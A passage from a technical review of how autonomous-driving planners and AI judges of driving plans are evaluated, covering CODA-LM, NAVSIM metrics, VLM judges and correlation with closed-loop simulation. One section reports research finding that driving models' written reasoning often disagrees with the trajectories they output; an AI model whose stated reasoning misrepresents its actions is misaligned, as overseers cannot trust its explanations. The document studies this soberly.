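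Sun and colleagues' other main argument is that a good measure should find largely the same hard scenes for different planners. They report that the worst tenth of scenes by RFS overlaps by only 25 percent between Poutine and RAP, while the scenes with added threats overlap by 73 percent. These figures aren't comparable, because larger sets overlap more by chance. The last column below, which isn't in the paper, gives the overlap expected if the two planners' hard scenes were unrelated.

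| Scenes counted as hard | Poutine | RAP | Shared | Share of RAP's scenes | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% by ADE | 16 | 16 | 9 | 56% | 11% |
| Worst 10% by RFS | 16 | 16 | 4 | 25% | 11% |
| Worst 50% by ADE | 76 | 76 | 46 | 61% | 50% |
| Worst 50% by RFS | 76 | 76 | 53 | 70% | 50% |
| Added threat | 80 | 63 | 46 | 73% | 53% |

When RFS selects about as many scenes as FluidTest, its overlap exceeds chance by almost as much, about 20 percentage points for each. The 73 percent is also a share of RAP's scenes, and it would be 57.5 percent as a share of Poutine's. RFS still does worse than ADE on the hardest tenth, with 4 shared scenes instead of 9. The score floor of 4 may contribute to this, because if more than 16 plans score exactly 4, the choice of the worst 16 among them is arbitrary.

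Planners won't necessarily fail in the same scenes. A planner that brakes late would struggle in different scenes from one that misreads cones, and a good measure would show that.

FluidTest's evidence against RFS is weaker than it looks from the headline figures, because it compares RFS with the judgments of three members of the team that built FluidTest, on the one-third of scenes that were easiest to judge. When RFS disagrees with those judgments, we can't tell which is wrong. But FluidTest reports how well its raters agree and publishes definitions of each fault, so others can check its ratings in a way they can't yet check Waymo's.

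### Rating plans when nobody recorded the drive

Sun and colleagues found that raters needed to see the recorded trajectory to produce stable labels. The trajectory shows what the scene required, for example by slowing for something that is hard to see in the images. The paper gives no agreement figure for raters without the trajectory, so how much less stable their labels would be is unknown.

RFS looks like the better template for a dataset such as CODA-LM because its formula doesn't use the recorded drive, but its ratings still depend on that recording. Waymo's raters watched all of it before they rated any trajectories, and the candidate trajectories came from a model that used maps and tracked objects.

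A rater who sees only a single photograph and one of LaViPlan's paths has much less information. Three of Waymo's five criteria (reaction time, needless braking and efficiency) are unusable because they concern timing, which a path doesn't include. Safety and legality are only partly usable, since whether a path is safe can depend on speed. FluidTest's outside raters struggled to read motion from trajectories even when they were also shown video of the past second and a recorded drive.

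Some of these problems can be fixed. A tester could state a speed for every image so that all raters judge the same situation. Two or three people could draw the paths they consider acceptable before seeing any planner's output, and other raters could then judge whether the planner's path adds a threat compared with those. Like CODA-LM's written driving suggestions, these reference paths would be opinions rather than recorded drives. Raters should be free to answer "not sure", and the paper should report how often they did, because that may be the most common answer for single photographs.

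Before relying on ratings made from a single photograph, researchers could test whether raters who see more give similar ratings. The original CODA includes 134 nuScenes images whose recordings still exist, nearly as many scenes as FluidTest used. One group could rate plans from the photograph alone, and a second group could rate the same plans with the video and the recorded drive. At seven seconds per plan and one plan per image, each rater would need about 16 minutes. If the two groups mostly agreed, researchers could place some trust in ratings on the rest of CODA. If they didn't, high agreement within the first group would show only that its members had made the same guesses about what the photograph leaves out.

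## AI models as judges, and plans judged by their wording

Human raters need training and time for every new planner, so some researchers have AI models do the judging. On CODA-LM, the AI judge usually reads a model's written driving advice, not a path. Other AI judges compare trajectories directly, but they have mostly worked on datasets with much richer labels than CODA-LM.

### How CODA-LM grades driving advice

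Chen and colleagues showed each model an image and asked for driving advice. GPT-4, working from text alone, compared the advice with the reference suggestion and gave it a mark from 1 to 10. They instructed GPT-4 to consider how rational, relevant and detailed the advice was, to favor specific actions over vague ones, and to ignore length. The benchmark score is the average mark multiplied by ten.

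GPT-4 also received example answers with scores. One answer earned an 8 although it called a motorcyclist a bicycle rider, because the rest matched the reference. Another earned a 2 because it gave general warnings about pedestrians, cyclists and speed limits, while its reference advised keeping a distance from a white SUV and steering around roadwork.

Because GPT-4 doesn't see the image, it can mark an answer down for mentioning a real hazard that the reference left out. It can also reward an answer that repeats a mistake in the reference.

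To check GPT-4 as a judge, Chen and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rank two models' answers to each of 50 sampled test cases. For driving suggestions, GPT-4 agreed with people 89.80 percent of the time. GPT-4V agreed with people in 69.39 percent of cases when it judged from the image alone, and in 87.76 percent when it also had the reference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the text-only judge, GPT-4, is better. But all these percentages fit a sample of 49 cases, in which GPT-4 would have 44 agreements and GPT-4V, given both image and reference, would have 43. If so, GPT-4 leads by one case, and its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 78 to 96 percent. Many of the pairs were also probably easy to judge, since average scores for driving suggestions ranged from 10.00 for MiniGPT-v2, which got the lowest possible mark on every image, to 63.30 for GPT-4V.

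Researchers still use the benchmark. *AppleVLM* (2026), which describes an end-to-end driving model, reports the same GPT-4 score. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) reports 75.4 for a modified version of the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, close to the 77.7 of CODA-VLM, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on CODA-LM. Both figures measure how well the models describe a marked object, not how well they give advice.

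*RAC3* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a final CODA-LM score of 74.46 for a system that finds the most similar corner case in a database and uses that case's text as a pattern for the new answer. This may help a model notice hazards, but it should also raise scores on any benchmark that compares wording with a reference, even if the advice is no better.

### Good advice, different driving

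A model can advise slowing down and moving left, then output a trajectory that goes straight ahead at full speed. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* measures how often the words and the trajectory disagree, using the KITScenes LongTail dataset:

1. Fixed rules classify the steering and acceleration in the planned trajectory.
2. A small language model converts the matching part of the written reasoning into a vector $z$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
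3. A program compares $z$ with a reference vector $\mu_c$ for each possible action $c$ and picks the closest:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos(z,\mu_c)$$

4. The coherence score is the share of the four steering and acceleration actions in the reasoning that match the trajectory.

In the table, full agreement means that all four actions matched. The researchers also used a simple model of the car's motion to turn the stated actions into a trajectory, which they scored with the Multi-Maneuver Score (MMS) from 0 to 10. The last column shows how often that trajectory scored higher than the planner's own trajectory, excluding ties.

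| Model | Full agreement (%) | MMS, own trajectory | MMS, stated actions | Stated actions won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7 | 2.15 | 3.49 | 79.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0 | **5.06** | **4.69** | 37.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9 | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46.2 |
| AutoVLA | 28.6 | 3.13 | 3.90 | **86.0** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6 |
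| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9 | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5 |
| OneVL | 39.1 | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80.0 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5 | 4.40 | 4.55 | 67.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | **50.3** | 3.65 | 4.01 | 75.8 |

Requiring all four actions to match is a strict standard. If each action matched 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would match in only 24 percent of scenarios. On average, between 50 and 77 percent of the individual actions matched. The program may also have misread some actions that did match. It classified reworded English action labels almost perfectly, but a model's full reasoning is harder to interpret.

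For eight of the ten models, the stated actions scored better than the trajectory. The exceptions, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, are the two best planners. Some of the improvement may come from running the actions through a motion model rather than from better decisions. MMS also penalizes jerky plans and plans that don't fit the car's current motion, and a motion model should avoid both penalties for any sensible action, which would help the weakest planners most. A fairer test would also convert each model's own trajectory into actions and run those through the motion model.

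The written reasoning had little effect on the driving. Removing it changed the MMS of the four driving-specific models by between −0.06 and +0.16. When the researchers made the Alpamayo models' reasoning nonsensical, the trajectories got only moderately worse.

Even a correct description in words leaves much of the driving unspecified. When the researchers converted the expert's recorded drives into the same kind of action labels and ran those through the motion model, the result scored 5.93, although the recorded drive counts as a 10. CODA-LM's suggestions are often even less precise than these labels, so a high score for advice is weak evidence that a model such as LaViPlan would produce a safe path.

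### Choosing between two trajectories

DriveCritic is a VLM that judges trajectories directly. Song and colleagues trained it to pick the better of two plans, using their NAVSIM pairs, each of which contains a human drive and an alternative. They built it because EPDMS applies its rules regardless of context. For instance, a car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a meter from the lane center for over two seconds, even when it is passing a stopped truck.

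In June 2026 Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, proposed dividing the work. A VLM looks at the scene and labels each of seven EPDMS rules "Useful" or "Questionable". Ordinary code then computes the useful ones from object boxes and lane maps. With $s_m$ the score on rule $m$, $w_m$ its weight, and $g_m$ equal to 1 if the VLM keeps the rule and 0 if it doesn't, the result is

$$S=\prod_{m\in P}\left(g_m s_m+1-g_m\right)\times\frac{\sum_{m\in A}g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_{m\in A}g_m w_m}$$

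$P$ contains the rules on collisions, drivable area and driving direction. $A$ contains progress and time to collision, each with weight 5, and lane keeping and comfort, each with weight 2. If a truck has stopped in the lane, a plan that passes it and a plan that waits can both be safe and comfortable.

| Plan | Lane keeping | Progress | All rules | Without lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the truck | 0 | 0.9 | 0.82 | **0.96** |
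| Wait behind it | 1 | 0.6 | **0.86** | 0.83 |

Dropping one rule reverses the ranking. But under the formula, the VLM can also drop the collision rule, which removes the collision penalty. The VLM is instructed to always treat collisions as relevant, but if people called a drive reasonable and it scored badly on any rule, even the collision rule, that rule is marked irrelevant in the training labels.

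Sun, Xie and colleagues compared judges on 862 of Song and colleagues' human-verified test pairs. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Trained for driving judgments | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 55.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 | No | 55.45 |
| EPDMS | No | 56.50 |
| Simple image classifier | Yes | 64.80 |
| ADE/FDE | No | 70.53 |
| DriveCritic | Yes | 76.33 |
| DriveJudge, 2 billion parameters | Yes | 80.63 |
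| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | Yes | **82.83** |

### Which pairs were left out

ADE and FDE do well here because one trajectory in each pair is the recorded drive. Its distance from itself is zero, so these metrics always rank it first. Their accuracy is therefore just the share of pairs in which the labeler preferred the recorded drive, 608 of 862.

The labeler preferred the human's trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs in the full set, or 78.2 percent. Always choosing the human's trajectory would therefore have done slightly better than the 76 percent that Song and colleagues report for DriveCritic on that set. DriveCritic isn't told which trajectory is the human's, so its result still shows some skill.

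Sun, Xie and colleagues removed 304 pairs they considered ambiguous, often because the plans differed only slightly in progress. The number of pairs won by the human also fell by 304, from 912 to 608. In the original set, the slower human drive had won exactly 304 of the pairs that differed only in progress, so the filter seems to have removed all of those pairs and no others.

This would favor DriveJudge. When two plans differ only in progress and the VLM keeps the same rules for both, the slower plan can at best tie with the faster one, and only if the VLM drops the progress rule. Near a hazard, the slower plan is often the right one, so these cases are important for a judge of rare situations.

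DriveJudge's high accuracy also depends on training with preference pairs. After learning from human labels which rules to keep, the smaller version chose correctly in 58.82 percent of pairs, barely better than EPDMS. Reinforcement learning on pairs built the same way as the test pairs raised its accuracy to 80.63 percent.

DriveJudge and EPDMS rank planners in nearly the same order. Sun, Xie and colleagues used both to score eight versions of three planners on the standard NAVSIM test. DriveJudge gave every version a higher score than EPDMS did, but only two neighbors in the ranking switched places, and they were 0.001 apart. DriveJudge's advantage may be larger on rare scenes, where rules conflict more often.

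### Weak spatial precision, or an unfamiliar standard?

Sun, Xie and colleagues attribute the errors of other AI judges mainly to weak spatial precision. In one of their examples, DriveCritic misses a vehicle blocking the road and wrongly classifies both trajectories as keeping to their lane. Code given the correct boxes and lane lines won't make these mistakes.

They tested this explanation on 1,083 clips of human driving that people had labeled reasonable or unreasonable. They measured AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random reasonable clip above a random unreasonable one. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

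| How the VLM judges | Untrained (AUC, %) | Fine-tuned (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a score directly | 50.06 | 68.67 |
| Chooses rules for code to compute | 56.13 | **77.95** |

Computing the rules from precise geometry added 6 points without fine-tuning and 9 with it. Fine-tuning, which taught the model what people consider reasonable, helped more, adding 19 points without the computed rules and 22 with them.

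GPT-5's results support this reading. It scored close to chance in the DriveJudge comparison, but Song and colleagues report that it scored 82 percent on progress-only pairs after they gave it instructions based on their labeling guide. The two sets of pairs differ, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

In the FluidTest study, Sun, Zheng and colleagues asked models whether a plan added a threat that the recorded drive didn't have. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 9B was right 55 percent of the time and ChatGPT 5.4-Mini 50 percent. Every plan ChatGPT flagged had an added threat according to the human labels, so it wasn't guessing, but it found only 8 percent of such plans. It apparently had a much higher threshold for calling something a threat than the researchers did, and a clearer definition might have helped.

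After fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reached 83 percent accuracy and a 9-billion-parameter one reached 79 percent, on different datasets. The published figures for the smaller model are consistent with 10 correct answers in a test of 12 cases, in which case its true accuracy could be between about 52 and 98 percent. Sun, Zheng and colleagues also report a perfect score on cases where all three human labelers agreed. That score is consistent with a test of about 14 cases, so the model could still be wrong on up to 19 percent of similar ones. It is also weak evidence of how well the model judges ambiguous plans, for which testers most need a judge.

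None of these three studies tests the successors to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as judges of driving trajectories, so their figures don't measure how well the best current models would judge. The closest evidence is Zhao and colleagues' indoor route-planning test, in which the newer GPT-6 Astra usually failed once the traveler had a realistic width. Planning a route is harder than judging one, but both require estimating clearance from an image.

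### Computing the verdict

Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026) argue that no model needs to learn whether a plan hits something, because the car's outline simply must not overlap an occupied area. However, a car on the road has no exact map of those areas. *DriveReferee* therefore trains a network to predict the map from camera images, then uses a fixed calculation to check the plan for overlap.

DriveReferee simulates the car following the plan and checks the car's four corners and center at each step. It records a violation if any of these points leaves the drivable area or enters a grid cell occupied by another vehicle. Among plans that pass, it ranks the one with the most clearance highest.

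To test the argument, Yu and colleagues gave a learned judge the same predicted maps and 66,385 labeled training examples. On 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, the learned judge and the fixed calculation each decided whether to replace a planner's first plan with a second one. The learned judge changed the average EPDMS, which is scored out of 100, by 0.01 points less than the fixed calculation did (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to +0.14). Training a judge therefore had no measurable benefit for these two rules once the map was given.

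A fixed rule such as DriveReferee can still misjudge a plan. Yu and colleagues gave it the true maps and compared its verdicts with NAVSIM's own collision and road checks on 5,300 plans from difficult scenes. It matched 91.0 percent of NAVSIM's verdicts, while calling every plan safe would have matched 73.5 percent. But it detected only 79 percent of the collisions and 63 percent of the departures from the road, partly because it uses grid cells 0.4 m wide and checks only five points on the car. In real driving it would also have to use predicted maps, which changed the estimated clearance from the road edge by half a meter on average.

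Geometric checks also cover only what someone has written a rule for. One of the failures that people labeled in DriveJudge's dataset is a driver running a red light, but none of DriveJudge's seven rules concerns traffic lights. DriveReferee's occupancy map contains only vehicles, so a plan that runs over a dog or a mattress could pass.

Neither system can be used on CODA-LM as it stands. DriveJudge's code needs object positions on the road, lane maps and the later positions of other road users, but CODA-LM has 2D boxes around objects in a single image. DriveReferee predicts its own maps, but it needs five successive frames and the car's recent movement to do so, and it needs the car's speed to simulate the plan. A VLM could still judge from a CODA-LM image whether crossing the lane line is justified. To check whether the path clears the cones, a tester would have to ask the VLM to judge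 by sight or estimate the cones' positions from the image, which would introduce errors because the estimate assumes flat ground and lacks calibration data.

### Judges that learn from other models

GPT-4V drafted the CODA-LM references that GPT-4 used for marking. People corrected both the drafts and the published marks. This should have removed clear errors, but the references may still reflect GPT-4V's choices about what to mention and how to phrase it.

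GPT-4V scored highest on driving suggestions, as expected if the references favor its style, but it ranked only fourth on describing marked objects, even though it drafted the references for both tasks. CODA-VLM's results are a clearer reason for concern. On a subset of 200 test images, fine-tuning on CODA-LM's texts raised the base model's score for suggestions from 29.24 to 60.83. The model may have learned to give better advice, or to imitate the advice in the references. Human raters could determine which by comparing its answers with the images, without seeing the references.

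DriveCritic's training labels have a similar problem. Song and colleagues labeled the human drive as better in all 2,626 training pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, and had GPT-5 label the other 1,938. If both kinds of label are wrong as often as they were on the test set, about 570 of the 4,564 training labels, or 12 percent, are wrong. Random errors would mostly add noise, but GPT-5's errors may be systematic, and DriveCritic could learn to repeat them. It could also learn to recognize human trajectories, because choosing the human one is nearly always right when a pair trades lane keeping against progress.

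Sun, Xie and colleagues write that GPT-4 annotated the test pairs and people checked the results. But Song and colleagues, who made the dataset, report labeling the pairs by hand, which would make the test labels less circular.

A judge may also share blind spots with the planner it judges. LaViPlan, DriveJudge and FluidTest's fine-tuned models are all built on versions of Qwen. If Qwen's training left it unable to recognize a cable hanging over the road, for example, LaViPlan might drive into the cable and a Qwen-based judge might approve the plan. DriveJudge's comparison of planners can't reveal shared blind spots of this kind, because the planners it compares (Hydra-MDP, DriveSuprim and ZTRS) aren't built on Qwen.

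Testers could check for shared blind spots by having people label faults in plans from several planners, some built on Qwen and some not, and having judges from different model families score the same plans. If a Qwen-based judge missed more of the labeled faults in the Qwen-based planners' plans than the other judges did, but did as well as they did on the other planners' plans, its approval of LaViPlan would be weak evidence that LaViPlan plans well.

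## Whether open-loop scores predict how a car drives

A high score from a person, a program or an AI judge matters only if planners that score high also drive well. Researchers can check this by scoring several planners on recorded scenes, running the same planners in a simulator, and comparing the two rankings. They have made this comparison for the common open-loop scores, but Oh reports no such check for the pictures or the box overlaps on CODA-LM.

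### Eight planners on two benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for 15 planners from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in which a planner drives 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offense, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 60.

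Eight planners had complete results on both benchmarks.

| Planner | PDMS | Progress | No at-fault collision | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | **99.5** | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | **89.2** |
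| DriveSuprim | **93.5** | **91.3** | 98.6 | 83.0 |

Wang and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a planner's two ranks and $n$ is the number of planners. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For PDMS and the driving score, the squared differences add up to 8, so $\rho$ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. The last column of the next table, which isn't in the paper, gives approximate 95 percent confidence intervals.

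| Open-loop measure | Planners | Correlation with driving score | Could be between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded drive (ADE/FDE) | 7 | −0.36 | −0.88 and 0.56 |
| PDMS | 8 | **0.90** | 0.53 and 0.98 |
| Progress | 8 | 0.83 | 0.29 and 0.97 |
| Drivable area | 8 | 0.71 | −0.01 and 0.95 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 | −0.22 and 0.92 |
| No at-fault collision | 8 | 0.45 | −0.40 and 0.88 |

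If an error measure is useful, smaller errors should go with better driving, giving a negative correlation. A correlation of −0.36 is weak, and seven unrelated pairs of values would produce one at least that strong 43 percent of the time (p = 0.43). The seven pairs printed in the paper actually give −0.14. Excluding TCP, an older planner with by far the largest error, changes the correlation to +0.37, so larger errors went with slightly better driving among the other six planners.

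PDMS predicts driving much better than ADE, and chance alone would rarely produce its result (p = 0.002). But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the seven planners in that row are a different set and were scored under a stricter protocol that also penalizes slow driving. The intervals overlap too much to show that progress predicts driving better than the collision check does.

The eight planners differ in sensors, training data and network size as well as PDMS, so the correlation doesn't show that raising one planner's PDMS would make it drive better. Wang and colleagues cite research from Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a power law within one family of models, but they note that this relationship doesn't hold across families.

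### Scores near the ceiling

The collision check may predict poorly partly because nearly every plan passes it. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5, so a few scenes can change their ranking.

Small differences between scores near 100 can still matter on a longer drive. If each score were the percent chance that a four-second plan avoids a collision, and plans failed independently, a planner at 98.3 would have a 71 percent chance of completing 20 plans in a row, or 80 seconds, without a collision. A planner at 99.5 would have a 90 percent chance. Yet VADv2, at 98.3, got a better driving score than SafeDrive, at 99.5.

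The top planners' overall PDMS is also approaching the maximum. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls NAVSIM's standard test "largely saturated", with the top methods scoring above 90. Among the five planners in the table with the highest PDMS, the rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score falls to 0.6.

*DriveZero* (2026) reports a planner with a PDMS of 95.3, above the recorded human drivers' 94.8. The human drivers had perfect scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and lost points almost entirely on progress, where they scored 87.5. The planner scored 92.5 on progress. If it had scored perfectly on everything else, its PDMS would have been 96.9. It therefore beat the human drivers by covering more distance, but lost points on safety or comfort that they did not.

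### Why rankings change

SafeDrive has the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision scores of the eight planners and ranks third on PDMS, but it ranks fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overly cautious driving, which loses points for being slow. Their own data make this doubtful, because the driving scores for these planners come from a protocol that reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive makes more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both move ahead of it on Bench2Drive.

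Chance may explain part of the reversal. The same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and most of the published scores come from single runs. SafeDrive is 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt and 9 behind VADv2.

*DriveE2E* (2025) also compared five planners' open-loop errors with how well they drove in simulations based on real traffic. VAD had the smallest error, but UniAD drove best, successfully completing 47 percent of its drives. AD-MLP, which uses no cameras, did worst on both measures.

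Small errors can also compound once the car moves. Wang and colleagues give the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly and loses about 2 percent of its progress score over four seconds. On a longer route, it might miss a green light, wait through the red one and eventually run out of time. They call this the snowball effect and offer it as a possible explanation, but they haven't tested it.

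### The Multi-Maneuver Score

KITScenes LongTail compares its Multi-Maneuver Score (MMS) with Bench2Drive's driving score. The researchers had one planner, SimLingo, drive Bench2Drive scenarios. They then picked key moments from the recordings, labeled reference trajectories for them, and scored what SimLingo did next.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* reports a Pearson correlation with the driving score of 0.59 for MMS and −0.45 for distance error, which again has the expected negative sign. Squared, these values mean that MMS accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in driving scores and distance error for about 20 percent.

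This supports using MMS to measure how well a scenario went, but it doesn't show that MMS ranks planners correctly, because only one planner drove. MMS also scored parts of the same drives that produced the driving scores, which is easier than predicting how a car will drive from a plan it hasn't yet carried out.

### Planning without looking at the road

A planner can get a good open-loop score without using its cameras, because a car's recent motion is a good predictor of where it will be in three seconds. In 2023, *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* introduced AD-MLP, a small network that received only the car's past positions, speed, acceleration and route command. Its average error on nuScenes was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, which used cameras. The command also revealed part of the recorded path, since it was set to "left" whenever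 the car would move more than 2 m to the left in the next three seconds.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* removed the past positions and still reached an error of 0.35 m. Such results are possible because about 74 percent of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. In the same paper, giving VAD blank camera images raised its error only to 0.46 m. Halving the speed it received, with the images unchanged, raised its error to 3.19 m.

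A planner can no longer get a top score from the car's own motion alone on NAVSIM, whose makers filtered out scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. When Löwens, Funke and Condurache (*Driving on Memory*, 2026) removed the cameras from DrivoR, a current planner, its PDMS fell from 93.7 to 72.9.

The planner then received stored image features instead, taken from up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of each test scene. These features can show the road layout and where traffic is usually dense, but not who is on the road now. The planner's PDMS rose to 91.1, higher than AutoVLA and ReCogDrive achieve with cameras.

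The car's initial motion often shows that the driver has already begun to brake, and the memories include the reason, such as a crosswalk ahead. The planner without cameras also drove more cautiously than the version with them, and a cautious car has little trouble in four seconds. Löwens and colleagues also ran both versions on other tests.

| Test | With cameras | With memories only |
|---|---|---|
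| NAVSIM (PDMS) | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| RealEngine, open-loop (PDMS) | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop (PDMS) | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine with inserted road users (PDMS) | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive (driving score) | 61.0 | 34.7 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes (HD-Score) | 36.4 | 32.2 |

The RealEngine rows are the clearest evidence that an open-loop score can miss a serious weakness. RealEngine uses scenes from NAVSIM, and the two versions perform about equally until the car's plans affect what it faces next. The tests cover only 14 ordinary scenes and 21 with inserted road users. HUGSIM shows that a closed-loop test can also miss the weakness. Its 87 nuScenes scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight.

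Some current planners with working cameras also rely heavily on motion history. Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time from Alpamayo 1.5 and measured how much its plans changed. Removing the motion history changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about 12 times as much on 120 clips of long-tail events, including work zones and dense pedestrian traffic. The cameras mattered much more for steering than for speed.

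Distance error can also fail to reflect which objects influence a planner's output. When Guo and colleagues removed irrelevant objects that had been influencing SparseDrive's plans, its open-loop scores changed by less than 0.1 m, though the test covered only 81 nuScenes frames.

### Faults in the closed-loop test

A correlation with Bench2Drive is only as informative as Bench2Drive itself. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that the benchmark's default controller sometimes steers toward the next point on the route instead of following the planner's steering. In some scenarios, it did so in more than half of all frames. This can hide a planner's drift or cancel the swerves around obstacles that a road-hazard test needs to measure.

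The researchers turned this behavior off on a subset of ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A program that used no sensor data, kept to 5 m/s and steered toward the route points scored 48.6.

They also found that UniAD had trained with a route point typically about 5 m ahead but received one about 65 m ahead during the test. With both faults corrected, VAD scored 46.2 on the full benchmark and UniAD scored 37.6. In the uncorrected results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD led VAD by 45.8 to 42.4.

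UniAD remains last among Wang and colleagues' eight planners after the correction, so the correlation stays at 0.90. SparseDriveV2 doesn't use the default controller. *Comfortably Stuck* doesn't test the other six planners, and changes in their scores could raise or lower the correlation.

Bench2Drive's code for scoring comfort mixes up degrees and radians and assumes the wrong sampling rate, so normal driving usually counts as uncomfortable. A parked car gets credit for a comfortable segment every second. Across eight planners, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time spent standing still. Comfort isn't part of the driving score, so this fault doesn't affect the correlations above.

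All these studies check open-loop scores against simulated driving, and none compares them with outcomes on real roads. Xiaomi's comparison of generated scenes with real driving comes closest, but it tests a closed-loop simulation, not an open-loop score.

### What follows for hazard photographs

Oh's box overlaps provide a rough check for collisions but don't measure progress. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the collision check was less closely related to driving performance than the other four NAVSIM measures, even though NAVSIM computes it from accurate positions. The product of the drivable-area and progress scores predicted the ranking as well as the full PDMS did, without a collision term. CODA-LM can't supply either score.

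However, a collision check could be more useful on hazards than in ordinary traffic. Planners fail far more often when an obstacle blocks their way, as in ExceptionDrive, so their scores are not all close to perfect and could better separate good planners from bad ones.

Cercola and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether overlap predicts crashes. On recorded scenes, VaVAM's plans overlapped obstacles much less often than Alpamayo 1.5's. In closed-loop simulation, the two planners collided at the same rate in the same scenes, and VaVAM left the road in most of its drives. VaVAM had moved sideways more, which the overlap measure counted as avoidance. This test used the car's full footprint on the ground, so a test using a thin line and 2D boxes is unlikely to predict crashes better.

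Single photographs do have one advantage, because they give a planner no motion history to copy. LaViPlan therefore has to get its path from the image, but it could still draw whatever path usually suits that kind of road without responding to the hazard, much as DrivoR did from memory.

### A study that could settle it

Neither the CODA paper nor the CODA-LM paper tests whether judgments of drawn paths predict driving. A direct test would need scenes that a tester can both photograph and let a planner drive through:

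1. **Choose 300 hazard scenes.** Up to 134 could be reconstructions of CODA's nuScenes images. The rest could come from CARLA, where Cercola and colleagues placed six kinds of obstacle.
2. **Make a CODA-style test.** The tester saves one camera image from a few seconds before each hazard and labels the obstacles with boxes. For the CODA scenes, the original photograph and labels will do.
3. **Score the plans.** Each of 24 planners plans from that moment, and the tester draws its path on the image. A program counts box overlaps, and two people who don't know which planner drew the path judge whether it is safe. An AI judge could score the same drawings.
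4. **Let the planners drive.** Each planner starts from the same moment and drives the scene twice with the hazard and once without it, using a controller that never overrides its steering.

The main outcome would be the share of hazard drives that each planner handles safely. A drive counts as safe if the car hits nothing, stays on the road unless leaving it is an accepted response, and either passes the hazard or stops where stopping is acceptable. The tester should write down the accepted responses for each scene beforehand. Impact speed would be a useful second measure, since braking late is better than not braking. The drives without the hazard would show which failures the hazard didn't cause.

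The number of planners matters most. Detecting a true rank correlation of 0.6 with 80 percent probability takes about 21 planners, and adding scenes can't make up for having only eight. With 24 planners, an observed correlation of 0.76 would have a 95 percent confidence interval with a lower end of about 0.5. Several versions of one model shouldn't count as separate planners, because they are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. With 300 scenes, sampling error in each planner's failure rate would be at most about 6 percentage points.

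The work is manageable. The planners would make 21,600 drives of 20 seconds each, or 120 hours of simulated driving. Rating each of the 7,200 drawings twice, at seven seconds per rating, would take 28 hours, which several people could share.

The tester should also score two dummy planners, one that never moves and one that always drives straight ahead. If the stationary planner gets the best overlap score, the score needs a progress term. The tester should leave both out of the correlation, because a single very weak planner can change it a lot, as TCP did.

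Two further comparisons would make the result more useful. The tester could check whether each planner crashes more often in the scenes where its drawn path looked unsafe. This would show whether the score can be used to find dangerous situations, in addition to weak planners. The tester could also compare the hazard scores with each planner's ordinary PDMS. If PDMS predicted performance in the hazard drives equally well, the photographs would add little.

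LaViPlan could take part only with an added rule for choosing its speed. All path-only planners would need the same rule, and the tester should report their results separately, because a good braking rule could make up for a bad path.
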